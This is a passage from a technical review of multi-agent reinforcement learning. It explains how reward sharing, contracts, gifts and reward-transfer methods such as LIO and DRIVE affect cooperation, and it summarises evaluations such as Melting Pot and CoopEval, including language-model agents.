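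Wolfe and Plotkin did not test reward sharing, but its effect can be calculated from their formulas. If both foragers explore at a rate of 0.28 and one stops, its reward falls by about 70 and its rival's rises by about 1,650. With reward exchange, stopping increases a forager's total reward if each keeps less than about 96% of its own reward and gives the rest to the other. This game needs so little sharing because the forager that stops loses much less than its rival gains.

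Sharing would also help where the distant site is so far away or so poor that both foragers stay put. Let $R^*$ be the smallest distant reward for which a forager on its own would explore. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that staying is an equilibrium for two selfish foragers when $R$ is at most half of $R^*$. The explorer bears the cost of leaving, while its rival gains the other half of the near reward. Adding reward exchange to their proof changes the condition to

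$$R \le \frac{2s-1}{2s}\,R^*$$

At $s = 3/4$, the limit falls from $R^*/2$ to $R^*/3$. With a team reward, the limit is zero. Exploring always raises the total in that case, because the forager that stays behind collects the full near reward.

Foragers that learn by small adjustments would find this harder. If the distant site is at least two steps away, exploring very slightly loses more reward than it gains for any share above one half. Only the team reward makes such slight exploration worthwhile, and the benefit is tiny. At an exploration rate of 0.02 and a distance of 4, the chance of walking straight to the distant site is 2 in 100 million, so a learner could easily miss the benefit.

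The remedy Wolfe and Plotkin did test is a signal that tells one forager when the other has found the distant site. With the signal, both foragers in the example above explore at a rate of 0.36 until one finds the distant site, and the other then stays at the near site. Together they collect 11,362, more than with any pair of fixed rates. In some cases, both foragers had explored even though another stable outcome would have given the pair more. The signal removed 45% to 100% of these cases when both foragers would have gained from switching to that outcome, depending on how far ahead they looked, but only 8% to 29% when one of them would have lost. It could not help when both stayed at the near site, because neither ever reached the distant site to send the signal.

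## How agents trained on shared rewards fare with strangers

After deployment, agents trained on shared rewards may meet agents from outside their training group. Their weights are usually fixed by then, so they keep acting as they learned to when they received part of every partner's reward.

### Help that no longer pays

Suppose an agent learned the Prisoner's Dilemma on the team average and now plays for an owner who receives only the agent's own reward.

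| | What the agent learned from | What its owner now gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 2 | 0 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 2 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

Whatever the partner does, cooperating gave the agent 1 more than defecting in training, but gives it 1 less after release. If the agent cooperates with a selfish stranger who defects, the agent gets 0 and the stranger gets 4. Had the agent defected too, each would have got 1, so cooperating leaves its owner 1 worse off and the stranger 3 better off. The agent also loses 1 by cooperating when the stranger cooperates, because it gets 3 instead of 4.

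In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent trained on shared rewards teaches a stranger that is still learning to defect. In the Stag Hunt, it can lead the stranger to hunt, which benefits both, as in the earlier experiments. Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend that an agent weight its partner's reward no more than its own, so that it sacrifices its own reward only when the total rises. The agent's owner can still lose under this limit, since it allows the agent to give up 1 so that a stranger gains 3.

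### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

A maker of self-driving cars cannot know in advance whether its cars will make up a small minority of the traffic or most of it. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* to explain the purpose of their test suite. The first version had 21 games and about 85 test scenarios.

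A group of agents trains in a game for a billion steps, with unlimited access to the game but no access to the strangers it will meet. The researchers then fill some of the player positions with agents from the group and the rest with bots they trained separately. They shaped each bot's behavior by rewarding it for chosen events, such as cleaning the river, and sometimes linked several of these skills with simple rules. One Clean Up bot, for example, cleans only while others are cleaning.

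In some tests, the trained agents are the majority and a few strangers join them. In others, one or a few trained agents join a population of strangers. In a third kind, every agent is a copy of a single trained agent, to see what happens if everyone behaves as it does. No agent learns during the tests. The score is the average reward of the trained agents only.

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with A3C and V-MPO, which are general-purpose learning algorithms, and OPRE, which was designed for games with several agents. They trained each algorithm once on individual rewards and once on the group's average reward. They skipped the group-average training in zero-sum games, where the average is always zero.

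### Scores with different kinds of stranger

Agents trained on shared rewards did worse overall than their selfish counterparts, but the result depended heavily on the game and on the strangers. The table averages the published rewards over the three algorithms. In these eight-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, players walk around collecting items that stand for the two choices. When two meet, their rewards depend on what each has collected.

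| Game | Strangers in the test | Trained on own reward | Trained on shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, 16 players | None | 16 | 60 |
| Commons Harvest | 2 that overpick and attack | 16 | 22 |
| Commons Harvest | 6 that overpick and attack | 16 | 10 |
| Clean Up, 7 players | None | 0 | 99 |
| Clean Up | 3 that never clean | 0 | 17 |
| Clean Up | 4 that mostly clean | 234 | 342 |
| Stag Hunt, 8 players | None | 29 | 31 |
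| Stag Hunt | 7 that hunt | 33 | 18 |
| Stag Hunt | 7 that play safe | 25 | 4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 8 players | None | 7 | 20 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 that defect | 7 | 6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 7 that always cooperate | 27 | 6 |

In Commons Harvest, the advantage of training on shared rewards disappears as more strangers join. Without strangers, agents trained on shared rewards collected nearly four times as much as selfish agents. They were still ahead with two strangers among the sixteen players, but behind with six. Strangers can take the apples that these agents leave to keep a patch growing. Selfish groups had little to lose to strangers because they strip the patches themselves.

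Clean Up is the main exception. Selfish groups never learned to keep the river clean, so they earned nothing on their own, and even a badly exploited group of cleaners earned more. Agents trained on shared rewards also earned more on average than selfish agents when they visited a population that cleaned for them. Selfish agents may have had too little practice picking apples, because hardly any grew during their training. With OPRE, however, selfish agents did better as visitors.

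Agents trained on shared rewards also scored low with strangers that weren't exploiting them. In the Stag Hunt, the right response to seven strangers that play safe is to play safe too, and the agents evidently had not learned to do this. Leibo and colleagues explain that the agents had met only cooperators in training and so had learned only cooperative strategies. But the agents also did worse among strangers that hunted. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they scored 6 among strangers that always cooperated, compared with 20 among themselves. A refusal to exploit cooperators cannot account for that drop, because mutual cooperation earns the same reward with any partner. The agents may have met fewer partners, or may have relied on other habits of the group they trained with.

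How to judge these scores also depends on whose reward is counted. A visitor among seven cooperators scores highest by defecting against all of them. Leibo and colleagues also measured the strangers' rewards, which were higher on average when the strangers met agents trained on shared rewards. The exceptions were the cooking and chemistry games, where those agents had not learned to do their part.

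These results come from one training run per method per game. Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with three runs, two of the algorithms and more than 250 scenarios. Agents trained on shared rewards again did worse overall but better in Clean Up. This time they also did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and two of the three versions of Commons Harvest. The games, bots and algorithms had all changed somewhat, so it is hard to know why the results differed. Neither kind of training was best everywhere in either study, and both papers conclude that agents need to balance self-interest and cooperation according to the situation.

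The 2022 scores also need careful interpretation because the researchers rescaled them, roughly so that an agent acting at random gets 0 and an agent trained selfishly on the test itself gets 1. In Coins, the game where picking up the other agent's coin reduces that agent's reward, random play is so harmful that every method scored well by comparison, even though none of the groups had learned to cooperate.

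### Roles that nobody else can fill

Agents can also fail with new partners because they learned to depend on the roles their training partners played. The successful Clean Up groups described above often have full-time cleaners. In a new group without cleaners, apples won't grow, and harvesters that never learned to clean will keep waiting for them.

*Melting Pot* exposes this weakness because it draws each trained agent for a test independently, so the same agent can fill several places. Suppose two agents in a group of seven have learned to clean, and the test draws four agents to play with three strangers that never clean. The chance of drawing no cleaner at all is

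$$\left(\frac{5}{7}\right)^4 \approx 0.26$$

and the chance of drawing at least the two cleaners that the group needs is only about 0.32. Copying one agent seven times is worse still. Seven harvesters leave the river dirty, and seven full-time cleaners pick nothing.

The group trained with V-MPO on shared rewards fits this pattern. Its members averaged 189 in Clean Up when they played together, 28 when three of the players were strangers who never cleaned, and 14 when all seven players were copies of one agent. In the open version of Commons Harvest, where all agents can follow the same rule of restraint, groups trained on shared rewards kept most of their reward when every player was a copy of one agent, averaging 54 instead of 60.

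Agents can develop rigid roles without reward sharing, too. In one of the chemistry games, players carry molecules around to keep two cycles of reactions running. A group of selfish agents trained with OPRE earned 238 when its members played together, but copies of a single member earned only 1.5. Reward sharing can make the problem worse when it rewards an agent for a job that earns nothing by itself, such as cleaning the river full-time.

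An agent that can do every job may still follow a rule that works only with the group it trained with. Clean Up usually goes most efficiently with two cleaners, so an agent might learn to leave the river whenever it sees more than two. In one test, six trained agents play with a bot that cleans only if at least two others are cleaning. When two agents clean, the bot joins them, making three. If one agent then leaves, the bot leaves too, and the remaining cleaner cannot keep up. The group therefore does best with three cleaners.

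The test with copies needs no strangers, so a developer can use it to look for rigid roles before release, and could even make it part of training. Leibo and colleagues suggest that when specialization matters, a group should have several members who can do each job, and that roles work best when agents adopt them in response to what others are doing.

### What later contests measured

In a contest based on *Melting Pot*, 23 teams submitted agents for 51 scenarios they had not seen. The winner used a policy written by hand for those particular games. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results to find out whether the best entries were also the most cooperative.

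The contest organizers had listed the social skills that each scenario required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness and following the conventions of strangers. Tešić and colleagues estimated how well each entry did when a skill was needed and when none was. High-scoring entries did better than others mainly when none was needed, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The estimates for individual skills are uncertain, because the analysis used only seven of the sixteen listed skills and several appeared in few scenarios. They still give reason to doubt that a high average score shows an ability to cooperate with strangers. The analysis doesn't compare shared and individual rewards, since teams could build their agents in different ways.

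*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that applied the same approach to language models. Its five settings included haggling, organizing workers for collective action and agreeing on a pub. The organizers supplied the language models, and contestants wrote only the code around them, which could add memory, calculations or fixed rules. In the final phase, the agents faced new scenarios with unfamiliar co-players, and the top five then played each other.

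Some agents did moderately well in negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm. Their failures show that cooperating with strangers is difficult even for agents that can talk. Because these agents had not trained together on a shared reward, the results don't show whether shared rewards would have made cooperation easier or harder. The contest also used models from 2024, and later ones may do better. Language models that do train as a team, like those described earlier, could develop the same dependence on familiar partners, for example by using abbreviations that only their training partners understand.

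### Human partners

Most experiments with people have used games in which both players receive the same reward, so neither risks being exploited. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested agents in a game based on *Overcooked*, where two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Agents that trained on the shared reward with copies of themselves learned to work with that particular partner. They did very well together but much worse with people, who timed their moves and divided the work differently. Agents that trained with a model of human play did better with people.

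In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues found a remedy that needs no human data. They trained a pool of partners separately, kept copies of each from early, middle and late in its training, and then trained one agent to work with all of them. The partners differ in skill and habits, so the agent cannot rely on a single division of labour. It worked better with people than agents trained with copies of themselves did, and people preferred playing with it. Kunal Jha and colleagues reported in 2025 that varying the kitchen layouts can have a similar effect. Their agents trained with a single partner across a great many layouts and then cooperated better with new partners, including people.

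Those methods still assume that both players want the same soup delivered. With mixed motives, an agent must also work out whether its partner intends to cooperate. Du and colleagues write that the agent has to reciprocate with willing partners, resist exploitation by others and adapt to unfamiliar conventions. One approach they describe is to train a response to each of several types of partner in advance, then choose a response based on how the stranger acts.

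### Switching to a selfish policy

In 2017, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich trained two policies for the same social dilemma, one on the sum of both players' rewards and one on each player's own reward. Their agent starts with the cooperative policy and uses the selfish one as punishment.

At each step, the agent estimates how much more its partner gained from its move than it would have by cooperating. The agent adds up these gains and switches to the selfish policy when the total passes a threshold. It cooperates again once the partner has lost more than it gained. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 in a round of mutual defection, compared with mutual cooperation, so one round of punishment is enough. A partner that keeps defecting alternates between 4 and 1, averaging 2.5 per round instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating.

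The agent itself averages only 0.5 against such a partner, which is more than the 0 it would get by always cooperating but less than the 1 it would get by always defecting. It accepts this lower score against stubborn defectors in order to earn 3 with partners that respond to incentives. The agent also needs a threshold, because its learned estimate of the partner's gain contains errors and it would otherwise punish harmless moves. But if it waits until the total exceeds 3, a partner can defect three times without being punished.

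Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in Coins and in a version of Pong in which scoring a point hurts the other player more than it helps the scorer. Their agents cooperated with each other and were hard to exploit. A selfish learner learned to cooperate when it trained against one of them, but it learned to exploit an agent that always cooperated.

The method doesn't need reward sharing when the agent meets a stranger, but it still needs it in training. To train the cooperative policy, a developer has to control both players in a simulator and know their rewards. Later, the agent must see the stranger's moves and judge them by what the stranger wants. If the stranger's real objective differs from the one in training, the agent may mistake an innocent move for a defection. It may also misjudge a stranger that cooperates in another way, such as by cleaning the river at a different time.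 A later version by the same researchers uses only the agent's own reward, and the agent cooperates as long as this stays high enough. This version works when the stranger's moves are hidden, but the agent can then mistake bad luck for defection.

In larger groups, punishment can also hit the wrong agents. Some *Melting Pot* bots in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate until somebody defects against them, then defect against everybody for the rest of the episode. Leibo and colleagues describe how one defector can set off retaliation that spreads until all the bots are defecting. To avoid this, an agent has to recognize individuals and remember what each has done.

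### Training with uncertain loyalties

Bowen Baker proposed in 2020 that agents could learn whom to trust if they were unsure during training who shared their rewards. His method, randomized uncertain social preferences, draws a new random table for every episode. Like the transfer matrix described earlier, the table sets how much each agent's training reward depends on each of the others'. Two agents may share their rewards fully in one episode and compete in the next. Each agent sees only a noisy, private version of the table, so it has to judge from the others' behavior who is on its side.

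Suppose half of an agent's partners share its interests and always help, while the other half help only a fifth of the time. After seeing one helpful act, the agent should put the chance that its partner is on its side at

$$\frac{0.5 \cdot 1}{0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.2} \approx 0.83$$

and after seeing the partner refuse, it should put the chance at zero. An agent that does well across many such episodes learns to help those who help it. A selfish partner then has a reason to help too, because helping makes it look like a friend and a refusal gives it away.

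Economists had already found that this kind of uncertainty can support cooperation. As explained earlier, selfish players defect in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma if they know how many rounds they will play. But David Kreps and colleagues proved in 1982 that even a small chance of facing a partner who reciprocates cooperation can make it worthwhile for selfish players to cooperate for most of a long game.

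Baker tested his agents with sharing switched off, so that each was selfish again. He reported that they reciprocated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, considered how a partner had treated others, and formed teams in more complicated games, with higher total rewards than agents trained selfishly throughout. The results mainly concern agents that had all trained this way, so they are weaker evidence of how such agents would fare with strangers from another developer.

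Training with this method requires even more central control than training with a fixed team reward, because someone must combine all the agents' rewards in a new way for each episode. Xiang and colleagues therefore class it with the methods that use information agents would not normally have. A developer with a simulator can provide both the control and the information by training its own agents together, without the consent of anyone those agents will later meet.

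## Agents with different owners that agree to transfer rewards

Owners without a common designer can still share rewards if they agree to do so. Researchers have tried four kinds of arrangement:

| Mechanism | Who decides | What changes hands | When | What an enforcer must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance commitment | All owners, once | A fixed fraction of every reward | Throughout the game | Each agent's rewards |
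| Trading reward shares | Both parties to a trade | A claim on part of an agent's future rewards | From the trade until both agree to reverse it | Each agent's rewards and who holds which claims |
| Contract for conduct | One agent proposes, all must accept | Payments for particular actions or results | When an agent does what the contract names | What each agent did |
| Gift | The giver alone | An amount the giver chooses | During play | Only that the gift arrived |

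### Fixed shares and traded shares

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two owners who cannot make an agreement each receive a reward of 1. If both commit in advance to keep slightly less than 3/4 of their rewards and give the rest to each other, they each receive 3. Willis and colleagues assume that this commitment is binding and leave open how to implement it. In most experiments with fixed shares, the researchers chose the shares, so the agents made no agreement.

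Kölle and colleagues let agents choose how much reward to share in a small version of Clean Up, where one agent starts in the river and the other near the apples. Before each episode, each agent picked the share of its own reward it wanted to keep, in steps of 20%. The higher choice applied to both, so either agent could prevent sharing by choosing 100%. Without sharing, neither agent had a reason to clean, and they collected very little. When they could choose to share, one learned to clean while the other harvested. Their joint reward only reached about 11, and the researchers could not tell whether it would stay there. With three agents, one again learned to clean.

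The same researchers also tested trading during play, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they had used to test optional sharing. Each agent starts with all of its own reward. At every step, it chooses whether to cooperate and whether to swap some of its shares for the other's, or to swap them back. Shares trade one for one, and only if both agents want to trade. When agents traded in blocks of 50%, they learned to cooperate, but slowly and only after drifting towards mutual defection. When they traded in blocks of 10%, each settled at about 40% of its own reward and 60% of the other's. Defecting in this game raises an agent's reward by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, so each could have kept up to two thirds of its own reward without having an incentive to defect.

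Trading worked where optional sharing had failed, probably because an agent that has traded away half its reward needs its partner's consent to get it back.

Swapping reward shares one for one suits identical agents. In Clean Up, cleaning earns no reward, so a harvester that swaps half of its reward for half of a cleaner's gains only if the swap causes the other agent to clean. Kölle and colleagues suggest adding a broker that sets prices for the shares.

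### Paying for conduct

Agents can transfer some of their reward to others in return for the behaviour they want, instead of sharing all of it. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract before the game, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. The contract assigns reward transfers to combinations of states and actions, and the transfers always sum to zero. Agents can still act as they like, but the contract changes their rewards.

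Their example is a fine of 1.5, which a defector pays to the other agent. If both defect, the fines cancel. Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, it gives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant, as it would be with any fine above 1, and two agents that cooperate never pay the fine. In Clean Up, a harvester could offer a fixed payment for every polluted square that another agent cleans. The cleaner would then be rewarded as it cleans, which should make it easier to learn what the reward was for than if it received a share of the reward from apples that others eat later. Under an earlier proposal, from 2020, agents could bind themselves to particular actions but could not pay each other, so no self-interested agent would agree to clean.

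Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, if agents see the full state and may write any contract, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each agent's plan is its best choice at every point in the game, including points the agents never reach, which rules out empty threats. The agent proposing the contract must leave each of the others at least as much as they would get by refusing, and it keeps the rest, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other agent would get 1 by refusing. The proposer can add a signing fee of 2 to the contract and end with 5, while the other agent ends with 1 and gains nothing from the deal. Christoffersen and colleagues say that this uneven split doesn't matter in many settings, such as a fleet of robots that need to coordinate, but is clearly unfair in others.

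The contract also has to fine the right agent. This requires either a record of everyone's actions or a game in which the next state shows who deviated from the plan. Holmstrom's team of workers meets neither condition, because output falls by the same amount no matter who slacked.

Christoffersen and colleagues compared contracts to gifts, selfish training and a single controller that chose every agent's actions, using groups of two, four and eight agents. The agents trained for 1 million steps in simple games and 10 million in Clean Up, Harvest and a traffic game. Agents that used contracts, and a training procedure designed for contracts, came close to the controller's total reward or exceeded it. An ideal controller would do at least as well as contracts, but this one had to choose among all combinations of actions and had not learned the best ones in the time available. Standard algorithms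 without the contract training procedure also came close to the best result in several of the games, but not all.

### Gifts during play

An agent can give a partner some of its reward without anyone's agreement, but nothing commits it to doing so. Once the partner has cooperated, a gift reduces the giver's own reward and brings nothing back in that game. A rational giver would therefore keep the reward, and a rational partner would expect this and defect. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that gifts leave the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged for this reason. Gifts can still influence an agent that learns by trial and error, because it repeats actions that earned it a reward.

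Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten agents in Harvest an extra action that sends a reward of 1, split equally among all agents within range. They compared three rules for where that reward comes from. In the first, the giver lost what it gave. In the second, each agent could give away up to 40 per episode without losing any of its own reward. In the third, each agent earned one unit to give away for every two apples it collected.

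Gifts helped only when they reduced the giver's own reward. Agents without gifts, and agents with either kind of free budget, overharvested from roughly episode 1,500 to episode 3,500. Agents whose gifts reduced their own reward had only a brief dip and reached their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. However, all the groups arrived at the same solution, and these agents just began using it earlier. They shot each other out of the game for 25 steps at a time until few enough agents remained for the apples to regrow. The experiment doesn't show that gifts taught agents restraint, and since agents could not tell each other apart, they could hardly have rewarded those that held back.

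Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning makes poor use of gifts. A gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has updated its policy, often many episodes later, whereas the giver's algorithm looks for benefits within the same episode. Their method, LIO, gives each agent a second network that decides on gifts. The agents play an episode, the recipients learn from it, and they all play again. Each giver then calculates how slightly different gifts would have changed the recipients' learning, and how that would have changed its own reward in the second episode:

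$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i = \sum_{j\neq i} \big(\nabla_{\eta_i}\hat{\theta}_j\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\hat{\theta}_j} J_i$$

Here $\eta_i$ stands for the settings of agent $i$'s gift network, $\hat{\theta}_j$ for agent $j$'s policy after it has learned, and $J_i$ for agent $i$'s own return from the environment.

They illustrate the method with the game Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 reward, so that the other can leave through a door and receive 10. Selfish learners never earn anything. But if the agent at the door gives the agent at the lever 2 for pulling it, the agent at the lever gains 1 overall and the agent at the door still gains 8. LIO agents consistently found the best outcome. Yang and colleagues also prove that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and they report a nearly optimal division of labour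 in Clean Up.

The result in Clean Up is weaker evidence than it seems, because ordinary selfish agents also came close to the best result when Gemp and colleagues trained them in the same version of the game. Gemp and colleagues note that this version had fast-growing apples and agents that always faced the same way. Kölle and colleagues tried LIO with three agents and saw no clear strategy emerge.

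LIO would also be hard to use between agents with different owners. In its basic form, each giver needs access to the recipients' networks. Yang and colleagues replace this access with a model that the giver learns from observation, but the giver must still observe or estimate the others' rewards and know how they learn. LIO penalizes large gifts but does not subtract them from the reward that trains the giver's policy, so, as Gemp and colleagues observe, total reward is conserved only approximately. Gifts also cannot teach a recipient anything if its developer has fixed its weights.

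### Would self-interested agents sign?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents are clearly better off signing if the alternative is mutual defection. This can be true even when the terms look unfair. In the game where agent 1's rewards are three times as large, agent 1 kept 6 of the 9 it earned after reward transfers, but it would have had only 3 without an agreement.

Chicken is harder. Two agents approach each other, and each can yield or hold firm:

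| | Other yields | Other holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Hold firm** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both agents keep slightly less than 2/3 of their rewards, yielding is dominant and each gets 3. But an agent that expects the other to yield anyway can get 4 by refusing to sign and holding firm. Willis and colleagues concede that in games like this, no transfer agreement is rational for every belief an agent might have.

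However, the agent should refuse only if it is fairly confident that the other will yield. If it thinks the other will yield with probability $p$ when there is no agreement, holding firm earns it $4p$ on average and yielding earns $1+2p$. Refusing beats the certain 3 from agreeing only if $p$ is above 3/4. Two agents this confident will refuse, hold firm and get nothing. An owner might also refuse as a tactic, to convince the other side that its agent will never yield.

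With more than two agents, the Prisoner's Dilemma itself can create this problem. In the three-player version, a cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the others and a defector gains 1. Suppose a contract binds only those who sign it. If two agents sign and cooperate, they get 1.5 each, more than the 1 they would get without a contract. The third agent stays out, defects and gets 4 instead of the 3 it would get by signing. Each agent therefore does best when the other two sign and it does not.

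Christoffersen and colleagues avoid this by giving every agent a veto, so that a refusal leaves everyone without a contract. But their game allows only one proposal. If negotiations could continue after a refusal, the other two agents would still gain by signing a contract between themselves, so the third could refuse and count on them to do so.

Agents might instead each promise payments unilaterally. In 2005, the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that this doesn't always lead to an efficient outcome, even if promises are binding and free to make and everyone knows the whole game. Suppose a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 5 instead of 4, and each agent promises the other 2 for cooperating. Both can then cooperate and get 3 each. But agent 1 can do better by promising instead to return anything agent 2 pays it, which cancels agent 2's offer, and to pay agent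 2 slightly more than 1 for cooperating while agent 1 defects. Agent 2 then does slightly better by cooperating than by defecting, and agent 1 gets almost 4.

Agent 2 could do the same, and they cannot both get almost 4 from a total of 6. So no promises that lead both agents to cooperate are stable. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as showing that unilateral promises cannot achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the result depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector gets the usual 4, the same approach earns agent 1 only 3, no more than it gets by cooperating. *CoopEval* adds that later work has looked at promises that agents increase step by step and at contracts that every agent must accept.

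### Dividing the gain

Even agents that want a contract may disagree about its terms. In the hot-dog example from the section on competitors, vendor 1 earns $300 and vendor 2 earns $100 when both go to the beach. If vendor 2 goes to the airport instead, vendor 1 earns $600 and vendor 2 earns $80.

Kalai and Kalai's coco value is one way to set the payment. It splits the game into common and opposed interests. For the common part, the vendors choose the outcome with the highest average profit, $340. For the opposed part, they consider a zero-sum game in which vendor 1 tries to maximize half the difference between their profits and vendor 2 tries to minimize it. Both would go to the beach in that game, where half the difference is $100 in vendor 1's favor. Vendor 1 therefore receives $340 + $100 = $440 and vendor 2 receives $340 − $100 = $240, so vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160 out of its $600.

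| Agreement | Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100 |
| Each keeps 90% of its profit | 548 | 132 |
| Contract that vendor 1 proposes | 580 | 100 |
| Contract that vendor 2 proposes | 300 | 380 |
| Coco value | 440 | 240 |

All four agreements produce the same total of $680. The coco value divides the gain equally here, giving each vendor $140 more than it would earn with no agreement. But it also rewards a vendor for being able to harm the other. Suppose vendor 2 could ruin both businesses for the day, leaving each with nothing. In the zero-sum game, this would prevent vendor 1 from earning more than vendor 2, and the coco value would become $340 each. Vendor 2 would receive another $100 because of this threat, even though carrying it out would eliminate its own profit.

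In 2013, Eric Sodomka and colleagues extended the coco value to games with many steps. Their algorithm, Coco-Q, estimates what each joint action is worth to each of two players, assuming that they will act jointly and make the coco payments from then on. Leaving out the learning rate, the update is

$$Q_i(s,\vec{a}) \leftarrow r_i + \gamma\,\mathrm{coco}_i\big(Q_1(s',\cdot),\, Q_2(s',\cdot)\big)$$

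where $s'$ is the next state. The sum and the difference of the two estimates separate at every step, so the algorithm in effect solves a team problem and a zero-sum game side by side. It gives both players a definite payment in every state and spares them from having to choose among several equilibria. In return, it needs both players' rewards in a common currency and a binding agreement to pay, and it covers only two players.

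### When the size of rewards changes

A fixed payment that is large enough to deter defection may become too small when rewards increase. If all rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma double, an agent gains 2 by defecting, and a fine of 1.5 no longer deters it. Transferring a fixed percentage of rewards avoids this problem. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) presents DRIVE, a method that also avoids it.

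In DRIVE, an agent that has just done at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference, and both adjust their training rewards by it. Suppose agent 1 keeps defecting against a cooperator, agent 2. Agent 1 sends 4, agent 2's average is 0, and the difference is −4. Agent 1 then trains on a reward of 0 and agent 2 on a reward of 4, as if they had swapped rewards, and cooperation becomes the better choice. The effect is weaker for an occasional defector. If agent 2's average is still about 3, a single defection leaves agent 1 with 4 − 1 = 3, the same as it would get by cooperating.

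Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve, with 20 runs each. When rewards stayed the same, a simpler method in which agents exchange fixed payments of 1 did about as well as DRIVE in the larger games. They then changed the rewards during training, for example by steadily raising them to five times their original size or shrinking them to less than 2% of it. DRIVE agents continued to cooperate. Cooperation among agents with fixed payments deteriorated in every case but one, and LIO agents kept cooperating only in Coins with four agents. When rewards repeatedly fell almost to zero, cooperation among DRIVE agents dropped briefly and then recovered.

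These changes affected every agent equally, as a change in market prices might. Owners who measure rewards in different units would still have a problem. If two agents both cooperate but one reports a reward of 30 and the other 3, DRIVE adjusts their rewards as though the first had exploited the second.

With more than two agents, the adjustments also may not sum to zero. If one defector earns 4 while two victims average 0, the defector loses 4 but each victim gains 4. This is harmless in a simulator, but if the agents had separate owners, someone would have to provide the extra money.

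DRIVE also depends on agents reporting honestly and on time. Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent gains no lasting advantage by staying silent, because it gives up the benefits of the exchange. But under their formula, an agent that always defects and reports nothing keeps its full reward of 4, so an owner who can change the agent's software would have a reason to turn the reports off. They acknowledge that false replies could penalise cooperative agents and that the method needs better protection against this.

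### Language models that draft their own contracts

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of sustaining cooperation among language models. They used six models released in 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash and told each one to maximise its own points. The models played four small games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a pricing game in which the lower bidder wins, an investment game that requires trust, and a three-player public fund.

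Under *repetition*, a model had an 80% chance of meeting the same partner again after each round. Under *reputation*, partners changed every round, but each model saw its partner's record. A *mediator* is a program that players can let choose their move. Everyone knows its rule in advance, such as cooperating if all players delegate and defecting otherwise. For mediators and contracts, every model drafted a proposal, the models voted, and each then decided whether to accept the winning proposal.

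In the table, 0 is the average reward if everyone defects and 1 is the average if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that score well become more common.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' own records | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | – |
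| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, almost always defected. Contracts did best in the mixed population, partly because the group needed only one good draft. In the public fund, 94% of drafts would have made cooperation at least as good as any other choice for every player. In the investment game, which was harder, most models managed this in only half to two thirds of their drafts.

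The contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than full cooperation would have given it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, although this mostly disappeared once the weaker models, which occasionally defected, became rare. In a Stag Hunt, where agreeing on the better outcome should be easy, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to help the two weakest models, perhaps because the contracts were too complicated.

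The researchers repeated each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing. Agreements in these games were also easier to write and check than most real agreements between agents would be, because each game could be printed as a table and the program running it had access to every move.

### What makes an agreement binding

None of these experiments tested enforcement. When agents traded shares, signed contracts or sent gifts, the simulator changed their rewards automatically. Christoffersen and colleagues say their agents have no way of "breaking" a contract, because payments are already part of the reward each agent maximises. In *CoopEval*, the program added and subtracted the points. DRIVE assumes that the agents follow its rules.

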